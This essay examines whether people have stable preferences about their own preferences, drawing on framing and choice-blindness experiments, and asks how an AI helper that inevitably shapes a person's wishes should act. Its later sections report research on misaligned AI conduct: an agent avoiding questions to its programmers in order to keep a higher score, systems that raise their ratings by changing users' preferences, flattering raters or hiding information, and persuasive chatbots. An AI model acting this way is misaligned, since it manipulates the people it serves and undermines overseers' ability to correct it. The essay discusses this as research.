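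In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have stable preferences but may have to discover them, rather than making them up as they go along. Their first choices in an unfamiliar situation can be impulsive and inconsistent, but with incentives, practice and feedback, they learn what they want. For example, someone may order an unfamiliar dish because the menu makes it sound delicious, but after five disappointing meals, the menu's description will no longer sway her.

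Plott had reason to take the psychologists seriously. In 1979 he and David Grether set out to discredit the work on preference reversals as applied to economics. They paid participants according to their choices and tested many alternative explanations, but the reversals persisted.

Some evidence also supports Plott. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies in which people could revisit their earlier choices between lotteries. Reconsidering tended to bring their choices closer to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

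But people can become consistent without discovering a preference. In an experiment that Sugden discusses, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people sensibly asked for more money to hear an annoying noise for longer, but the arbitrary number they had started from still influenced their prices. Anyone who saw only one person's prices would have thought that person knew what the noise was worth to them. To show that people discover a preference, we would need to see people with different starting numbers arrive at the same preference.

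The woman also can't easily practice the choice she faces. She has lived a hundred years and has some idea of what another would be like, but she has never died. She may know more about her meta-preferences, because she has kept some resolutions and broken others, but she never found out how her life would have gone if she had kept the ones she broke.

### "Live to" and "die by"

Payne, Sagara, Johnson and colleagues later applied the idea of construction to people's beliefs about how long they will live. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief* (2013), they asked some people how likely they were to live to various ages, and others how likely they were to die by those ages. The two questions are equivalent, since someone with a 60 per cent chance of living to 85 has a 40 per cent chance of dying before then. Yet across three studies with 2,300 respondents, estimated life expectancies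 were between 7.38 and 9.17 years longer with the "live to" wording. The researchers think this is because each wording brings different information to mind. Someone thinking about living to 85 might remember a grandmother who reached 95, while someone thinking about dying by 85 might remember an uncle's heart attack.

The effect depends on what kind of answer people have to give. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, tested the "live to" and "die by" wordings with 417 people in Britain, asking some for percentages and others for an age. "Die by" again lowered estimates of life expectancy, by six or seven years, when people gave percentages, but raised them by three years when people named an age. In a second, nationally representative survey, people gave an average age of 83.5 when asked what age they would die by and 81.7 when asked what age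 they would live to.

Comerford and Robinson did not expect the reversal and could not explain it. Part of the original effect may come from people's difficulty with percentages. Of the 220 people who had to answer in percentages, 28 said they were more likely to be alive at an older age than at a younger one, and 24 of those 28 had answered the "die by" questions. Since the direction of the effect can change, an interviewer can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a few years.

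These experiments are about how long people expect to live, and people can be wrong about that while knowing exactly how long they want to live. But many people say they want to live to about the age they expect to reach, so a question that changes the expectation might change the wish too. Wording can also affect how people feel about the time ahead. Kerry and Embretson randomly assigned 207 full-time workers aged 45 to 60 to one wording or the other, and those who answered "die by" questions saw their future as more limited.

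A related effect bears on Armstrong's example. In *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy* (Faro, Tetik and colleagues, 2025), people felt they had less time when told they could expect "34 more years" than when told they would live "until the age of 84". A number of years makes people think of an amount that can run out, whereas an age seems like an abstract point in the future. In an earlier version of the work, Tetik, Faro and Zhang (2022) report that the difference shrank when people first listed ten things they wanted to do before they died. The wording may also affect what people do. According to London Business School's *Why we think we'll live forever*, people over 40 engage more with looking after their health when they hear how many years they have left.

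The woman's two wishes use these two formats, since one names an age and the other an amount of time. On her hundredth birthday, her doctor could offer the same treatment by asking "Would you like one more year?" or "Do you want to live past the age at which you meant to die?" If she said yes to the first and no to the second, part of her conflict would come from how she describes her options to herself. The experiments are a reason to check for this, but they measured how long people expected to live and how long that felt, not how long they wanted to live.

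### Dates and delays

Wording affects ordinary preferences as well as beliefs. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (2005), Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and colleagues studied choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. They described the wait either as a delay, such as "in six months", or by its end date, such as "on October 17". People were more patient when they saw dates. The sums and waits were the same, so a person offered both versions could reject the later payment in one and accept it in the other.

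This makes it harder to use measured impatience to decide which of someone's preferences to trust. An economist who asks about delays may conclude that a person has a problem with self-control, while a colleague who asks her about dates may find much less to correct. One could defend asking about dates because they help people see how a payment fits into their plans, or asking about delays because they remind people that waiting has drawbacks. We might ask the person which description she would rather be guided by, but that is a question about her meta-preferences, and her answer could also depend on wording.

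### Defending a choice one did not make

Asking people for their reasons may not reliably show whether they have a considered preference. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of cases, or about 26 per cent including those who later said they had suspected something.

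Many of the others explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this "choice blindness".

People have little at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces, but Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they gave 160 people a questionnaire on a clipboard that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden had now apparently agreed that it should be permitted. When the experimenters asked people to explain their ratings, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the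 opposite of what they had originally said.

Some of these people may have been reluctant to contradict the experimenter or assumed they had misread the question the first time. A person who can argue for both sides may also still hold one view more firmly. But the results show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. If the woman's notes wrongly recorded that she had asked to be guided by her earlier plan, she might explain to her doctor why that was the right decision.

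Armstrong says that when people can't justify their values, they often keep them and find new reasons for them. In his example, someone thinks it is fine to eat pigs but wrong to "defile" the human body with liposuction, because humans have souls and pigs don't. If that person stopped believing in souls, he might give up pork or accept the operation, but he might also keep both opinions and start saying that eating pigs is natural and traditional.

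### Showing people that they have broken their own rules

People with no stable views about how they ought to choose would have little reason to correct a choice that broke a rule they had accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people correct such choices. They explained six rules of rational choice to 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. One rule was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a lottery chosen for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves, and real money could depend on the decision. They then chose between lotteries that tend to lead people to break the rules. Finally, the experimenters showed them each choice that broke a rule they had accepted and let them change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

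On average, about 85 per cent of people accepted each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered reversed rules, such as preferring C to A in the example above. Only about 11 per cent accepted these. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted.

| Response to the conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
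|---|---|---|
| Changed the choice to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% |

Many people endorsed a rule in the abstract, saw that they had broken it and sided with the rule. This suggests that they had a view about how to choose and had failed to apply it, which is evidence against the idea that people make up all their preferences on the spot. But accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

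The results also varied with the rule and the setting. People changed their choices in 79 per cent of conflicts with one rule but 29 per cent of conflicts with another. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested a single rule online with 500 people, 75 per cent accepted it and 25 per cent accepted its reverse. But people who then broke the rule they had accepted responded in nearly the same way whether it was the original or the reverse. They changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts. Some of them were probably going along with whatever rule they were shown.

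Two later studies make the original result look less general. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence for only two of the six that people regard violations as mistakes. They suggest that the other rules may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

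Herweg and colleagues thought that showing sensible rules beside absurd ones made the sensible ones look better, so they changed the design. They left out the reversed rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the first lottery gives a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9, while the second gives the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. The first is better by the usual standard, but one random number determines both outcomes, and for a fifth of the possible numbers the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to learn she had just missed €30 might deliberately choose the second.

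With these changes, the share of people who accepted a rule ranged from about 40 per cent to over 80 per cent. Of the patterns of behaviour that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify as either intentional violations or mistakes, about 70 per cent were intentional. People's opinions about rules may therefore depend on how researchers present the rules, though the two experiments differed in too many other ways for us to be sure.

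### How much of this evidence is about meta-preferences

Very little of this evidence concerns preferences about preferences. The life-expectancy experiments measured beliefs and feelings about the future, and the studies of bets, delayed payments and faces measured ordinary preferences. The moral questionnaire comes closer, because one version covered general principles, such as whether being moral means following society's rules or weighing consequences. The work of Nielsen and Rehbeck and their critics comes closest, because accepting a rule means preferring that one's choices satisfy it. But these rules only require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, so they don't determine whether someone who is afraid of death should act on that fear. No researcher in these studies asked people which of two conflicting desires they would rather act on and then varied the wording of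 that question.

Meta-preferences may be more or less stable than ordinary preferences. They might be less stable because people seldom have to state them and get little feedback when they do. But they might be more stable because, as Armstrong notes, people tend to see their values as fundamental and part of their identity, and their preferences as more incidental. Someone who has been sober for ten years has probably thought much harder about whether to act on a craving for alcohol than about what to have for lunch. Many people who ask for self-binding directives have probably thought hard about which of their wishes to trust. But the woman of 100 may have no comparable experience of the conflict she faces.

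### An experiment that would help

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that researchers could use their method to study consistency over time. For example, researchers could combine it with the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, in which students divided tedious work between two dates, first in advance and then again when the work was about to begin. Students who changed their minds would have a real conflict between an earlier and a later preference. The researchers could ask these students which division should count, and then carry out the one the students chose.

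Before answering, half of these students would read that some people abandon a careful plan because of a passing mood, and the other half that some people stick to an old plan despite what they now know about themselves. To detect a difference of ten percentage points, such as 50 per cent against 60 per cent siding with the plan, the researchers would need roughly 400 students in each group. If only half of students changed their minds about the work, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,600 to find those 800.

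The wording might also change an ordinary preference by making students more or less willing to work that day. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to ask students for their preferred division of work again after they had read the sentence. If the preferred division stayed the same but the two groups disagreed about which division should count, the wording would have changed a meta-preference.

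The students would then repeat the procedure with new tasks over several weeks. At the end they would see both sentences alongside all their earlier answers, and could revise those answers or say that they had no view. If the two groups disagreed at first but gradually came to agree, that would support Plott, because the students would seem to be finding out what they wanted whichever sentence they had started with. If each group instead settled on the answer that its first sentence had suggested, their meta-preferences would be stable, but only because of the wording they happened to see first. If the wording made no difference even at the start, people's meta-preferences, at least about an hour of dull work, would be better formed than the research on ordinary preferences suggests.

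## What a helper should do when its help shapes the answer

If a person's view about which of her wishes should count depends on how somebody raises the question, whoever raises it partly controls the answer. This is a problem for any helper, meaning a person, institution or AI system that tries to satisfy someone's preferences on her behalf. In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong imagines an extreme case in which we are arranging the woman's appointments. She has no settled view about which wish should take priority, and we can't avoid sending her to one of two philosophers first. Professor R. T. Long will advise her to follow her long-term preferences, while Paul Kurtz will advise her to pay attention to her short-term ones. She will argue with whichever philosopher she meets first, accept his advice, and never change her mind, even if she later meets the other one.

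### Why "satisfy her preferences" gives no instruction

A helper can usually find out what someone wants and then provide it, but here the appointment the helper makes affects what she will want. If she meets Long and her doctor lets the treatment lapse at 100, she gets what she wants by then. If she meets Kurtz and her doctor keeps renewing the treatment, she also gets what she wants. The helper therefore can't choose between the appointments by aiming to give her what she will want. It can't rely on her preferences before the meeting either, because her two wishes conflict and she hasn't decided between them.

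A helper might break the tie for a reason that has nothing to do with her. Letting a treatment lapse is cheap and always works, whereas renewing it is expensive and may fail. If the helper expects to grant every wish to let the treatment lapse but only 80 per cent of wishes to renew it, sending her to Long will give it a higher success rate. If it instead counts the wishes it grants, sending her to Kurtz will give it a higher count, because she will have a new wish every year.

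Armstrong applies the case to AI systems that learn people's preferences while serving them, because they will have many opportunities to shape those preferences. A doctor may see the woman twice a year, but an AI assistant that answers her questions, suggests what to read and arranges her appointments could influence her several times a day, without anyone intending it to. Armstrong told a reader that the system could successfully model her as having a mixture of preferences that depends on which philosopher she meets first. The system could then predict how each appointment would affect her, but it would still have to choose one.

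### Averaging over futures the helper has not rigged

The helper could try Armstrong's rule for unformed values, which averages over futures without undue influence. In the earlier example, the woman's long-term preference wins if her meta-preference against letting fear decide has a weight above 1/3. Suppose that a meeting with Long would leave this weight at 0.5 and a meeting with Kurtz would leave it at 0.1. If p is the probability that she meets Long first, the average weight is

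0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.4p

This is above 1/3 when p is above about 0.58, so the long-term preference wins at 0.6 and the short-term one at 0.55. But the helper makes the appointment, so the helper chooses p.

Tossing a coin is not neutral, because the result depends on which options the helper chooses between. With p at 0.5, the average weight is 0.3, and the woman gets her treatment. But if the town has three philosophers, two who would persuade her as Long does and one who would persuade her as Kurtz does, and the helper picks one of them at random, then p is 2/3, the average is about 0.37, and the same woman's treatment lapses.

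Averaging also doesn't settle what the helper should do after the meeting. Suppose the coin sends her to Long, who permanently convinces her that she shouldn't decide out of fear. If the helper acts on the average of 0.3, it renews the treatment against her settled view. If it acts on her actual weight of 0.5, how long she lives depends on the coin flip.

A better baseline for judging outcomes might be the preferences a person would have had if the helper had done nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider this rule for AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The helper then can't pick p to suit itself. But Armstrong rules this out in his case by making the helper choose, and in ordinary life what would happen without the helper may not be fair. The first person to advise the woman might instead be the nephew who expects to inherit her house.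 As Carroll and colleagues point out, a helper that follows this rule also gives up on helping people form better preferences than they would have formed anyway.

### Brief questions and full disclosure

Armstrong's restriction to short hypothetical questions would rule out an afternoon of persuasion by a philosopher, but even a few words can change an answer. A helper can also influence an answer without asking a leading question. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that an AI system could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use a word that they understood differently. It could also choose examples that supported a general principle it was biased toward. People tend to respond differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar, so the system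 could ask about whichever case supported the principle.

The helper could ask the woman in several wordings, on different days, and accept her answer only if it stayed the same. This would protect her from accidental influence. But if her answers varied, the helper would learn only that she had no settled view, which it already knew in Armstrong's case.

One of Armstrong's readers suggested telling the person that her preference depends on which philosopher she meets, in case this leads her to a new judgement. She might say she would rather see Long, because she has always wanted someone to talk her out of her fear. Choosing Long would be a kind of self-binding, and it seems better than having the helper choose for her, since she would know what effect the meeting would have. But she might have no opinion about which philosopher to see, and choose by mood or by asking a friend. The order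 in which the helper described the two philosophers might also affect her choice. The reader conceded that the idea was far from fully general, and that an AI system might have to simulate the person accurately to show her how she would react.

### Extrapolating her ability to reason

Another reader thought a helper should extrapolate people's ability to do philosophy, not their preferences, and use that ability to work out what to do about the preferences. Armstrong asked whether there would be only one way to do this. The reader was hopeful because many philosophical problems seem to have correct solutions, such as the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about someone who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. Armstrong replied that problems about rationality seem to have correct solutions but problems about values do not.

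The reader's proposal would help if the woman's conflict came from bad reasoning. For example, better reasoning would correct her if she believed that wanting another year every year commits her to wanting to live forever. But Long and Kurtz, who both reason for a living, have reached opposite conclusions. An improved version of the woman might agree with either of them, depending on what she thought about first.

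### Keeping her in control

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), has proposed systems that serve a person's short-term preferences. He means what the person would want the system to do now if she thought about it, which can include helping with a plan for the distant future. At 40, for example, the woman might want help writing an advance refusal of treatment. Christiano also includes the wish to stay in control and well informed. A helper can't learn whether it is satisfying that wish just by asking her, because she may not know that she has lost control of her affairs or that others are withholding information from her.

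The wish to stay in control counts against meeting either philosopher, since each would end her ability to change her mind. This is useful guidance in ordinary life, where a helper can nearly always avoid arranging such a meeting, but it doesn't help when the helper has to arrange one. It is also not entirely neutral between the woman's two wishes. If staying in control means being free to decide again every year, it suits someone who sides with Kurtz. Someone who wants to bind herself might be annoyed by a helper that kept reopening the question.

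The proposal also depends on what "if she thought about it" means. Christiano considers it debatable whether any idealised process of reflection reveals what a person actually wants. For instance, reflection might make her more selfish, and her present self might not want a helper to act on the preferences she ended up with.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which change how options are presented but leave people free to choose any of them. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A reminder would pass this test if the woman already wanted to refuse treatment but kept forgetting to sign the form. But she has no judgement to give before she meets a philosopher, and afterwards she will judge that the meeting did her good, whichever philosopher she met.

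Sunstein (2020) discusses the general difficulty in an article with the same title as Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. He asks what people prefer when their situation may depend heavily on whether they have to opt in to a scheme or opt out of it. He also describes an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat. In his view, regulators should start by respecting well-informed, sufficiently unbiased choices that affect only the chooser, but may overrule such a choice when it would make the chooser's life go badly.

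Sunstein compares helping people reach their own goals to a satellite navigation device, which lets drivers choose where to go and then helps them get there. Armstrong's helper has to choose the destination too. It could choose by judging whether a year past 100 would be good for the woman, which may be the best it can do if the year would clearly be terrible or wonderful. But it would then be using its own judgement of her welfare, which the phrase "as judged by themselves" was supposed to avoid.

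### Why a system may gain by changing what people want

So far the helper has had no stake in the woman's answer, but an AI system that receives a higher score for satisfying preferences may have one. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong illustrates this with a deliberately absurd agent that gives a probability of one half to each of two sets of values, one that counts only cakes baked and one that counts only deaths caused. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which values are correct.

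Suppose the agent has worked out that they would answer "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cakes, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, which score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some of its score to make sure it heard the answer. Its choice depends on which values are easier to satisfy, not on a preference for cakes or deaths as such.

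Armstrong proposes a condition to prevent this, which he calls conservation of expected ethics:

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

Here u is any set of values and a is any action. The agent may learn which values are correct, but no action may shift its probabilities in a direction it can predict. For example, a fair question could move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, if both were equally likely. Armstrong shows that the condition must also hold if we assume any particular fact. Otherwise, an agent that expected to hear "the right option is the harder one" would avoid hearing it, even though this would not change the overall probability of either option.

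The condition stops the helper from gaining by choosing which philosopher the woman meets. Suppose the helper thinks her long-term and short-term preferences are equally likely to deserve priority. If it treats her opinion after meeting Long as proof, sending her to him raises the probability for her long-term preferences from 0.5 to 1, as it predicted. To satisfy the condition, it must treat her opinion as uninformative, because she would agree with Long whether or not he was right. Its probabilities then stay at 0.5 whichever philosopher she sees. This removes its reason to rig the meeting, but it still doesn't know which philosopher to send her to.

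Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent, which pursues one set of values until its programmers change them and then pursues the new set. The agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. This design, too, removes a bad motive without providing a better one.

### When the person's own preferences can change

The cake example concerns an agent's beliefs about which values are right, while Carroll and colleagues study systems that can change the preferences of the people they serve. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the system scores −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then scores 100 each time it shows them to him. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, converting him gives the highest total over any period of three or more steps.

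Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring such a system and find serious drawbacks in each. The table applies five of these scoring methods to Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Preferences that judge the outcome | What the system does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | Converts him, given enough time | Rewards changing him |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
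| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep an existing conspiracy theorist as he is |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on them |
| All those he could come to have, which must all favour acting over doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often forbids doing anything |

The last rule resembles the multiself Pareto criterion, but it also includes the preferences of selves who may never exist. In Armstrong's case, the woman who has met Long and the woman who has met Kurtz would disagree, so the rule would require the helper to do nothing, which is impossible.

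Judging by a person's initial preferences doesn't always protect him from change either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek very much wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he wanted to stop.

Making a system plan only a short way ahead may give it less reason to change someone's preferences for a higher score later, but a short horizon has its own dangers. Carroll and colleagues support part of the case for short horizons with a theorem about a simple setting with one possible, permanent change of preferences. If the system can achieve a higher average score with the new preferences than with the old ones, it will do best by changing them whenever it plans far enough ahead. A system that considers only the next click, however, will choose clickbait, even if this makes users lose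 trust in it and enjoy everything less afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues think existing systems come close to the first two rows of the table. Some recommender systems, which choose what users of a platform see, learn to maximise engagement as it happens. Developers also train chatbots on ratings that people give after a finished answer has had a chance to influence them. A chatbot could therefore learn to raise its ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, and it shows what behaviour the training rewards, not how often systems learn that behaviour.

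### Platforms that mistake behaviour for preference

A system can also serve people badly without changing what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl because the guest seems to love crisps, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

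In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a side that plans. The planning side gets an average value v from each item it still wants to see, and it could spend the same time on something else worth W. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p an item also appeals to the impulsive side, which moves straight on to the next one, whether or not the planning side wants to stop. The user's expected benefit from a visit is

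(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down.

| Impulsive appeal (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

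A platform that wants its users to be happy, but judges this by how long they stay, will raise p to 0.714, where visits are as long as they can be but worth nothing to the user. If p rises any further, she quits. The platform could also have lengthened visits to 7.5 items without any impulsive appeal, by making its content interesting for longer (raising q to about 0.87), and she would then have gained a benefit of 3.75. Nobody can tell from the length of her visits alone which change the platform made.

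Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the planning side's preferences are the user's real ones. This is much like setting β to 1, and anyone who rejects the long-run criterion could object to it for the same reasons. Still, the user in the model gives the planning side some support when she quits, since her impulsive side doesn't decide whether she visits at all.

### What people approve of at the time

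To test whether real systems do this, researchers need to compare what users choose or approve of at the time with what they think later, but few do. Research on recommenders often uses "regret" to mean the losses a system incurs while it tries out different recommendations. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead uses it to mean what the user loses by following a recommendation, and notes that only a few studies take that approach.

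Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed the same people over time. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with its user by being warm, joking and talking about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked with briefly every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

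Meanwhile, users of the relationship-seeking versions became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they did not find these versions more helpful, and the month of conversations had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long run.

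The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people want from it, because participants were randomly assigned to different versions. It is less direct evidence about considered preferences. The engagement ratings were all immediate reactions, so they show that the appeal faded, but not whether people would rather have avoided becoming attached.

Records of ordinary use have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Even the most common severe type, which concerned beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.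 But in some conversations, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether to leave a partner, and accepted the assistant's verdict.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". This was partly because regret was often one of the signs used to identify these conversations. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. A helper that judged itself by users' satisfaction at the end of a conversation would count these conversations as successes.

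Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would encourage such behaviour. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. The researchers generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit harmful deference, then selected the answer that a standard preference model scored highest. This barely changed how common harmful answers were. The incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe was therefore weak in this test, but the preference model also did little to discourage the behaviour. It had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a model trained only on users' approval might have done worse.

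### How persuasive an AI system can be

Armstrong's philosophers always succeed, and their effect is permanent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives some idea of how far real AI systems are from this. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. People rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system.

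The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. When the researchers limited them to about the length and pace of a debater's messages, they did no better than debaters with extra coaching. This supports Armstrong's preference for brief questions only partly, because the coached debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. An assistant that made forty claims to the woman about life after 100 might therefore sway her whether or not they were true.

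When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. In another experiment, an AI system raised much more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

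A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to persuade someone permanently, at least on questions of policy. If an assistant talked the woman into signing a refusal of treatment at 40, she would have sixty years to return to her own opinion and revoke the refusal. But if it talked her into refusing treatment in the week before her hundredth birthday, she would die before the effect wore off. The study also didn't test an assistant that people talk to every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the practical importance of AI persuasion may depend on how often people have such conversations. The participants discussed public policy, and people may be easier or harder to sway about which of their own wishes to act on.

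### Judging a helper by its role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what aligning an AI system with a person would mean once her preferences change or conflict. It proposes that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people the assistant affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

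Some plausible standards would help the woman without settling which of her wishes is right. A good assistant would not have a financial interest in her answer. It would tell her how each philosopher was likely to affect her and let her choose. If their effects were not permanent, it could arrange for her to meet both, then ask her again some months later, when most of the persuasion had worn off. It would start early enough to leave time for this. If she asked the assistant itself which wish to follow, it could help her work out what she cared about before offering an opinion, or ask whether she wanted one. Sharma and colleagues counted such replies as respecting a user's judgement.

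Standards like these would rule out much of what a system might do to raise its own score, but the people who set them would still have to decide how hard an assistant may argue with someone who seems to be making a terrible mistake, and whether it should keep raising the question with someone who has asked it to stop. They might also set different standards for different roles. A hospice nurse and a specialist in extending life could both do their jobs well and still, if they had to choose, send the woman to different philosophers.
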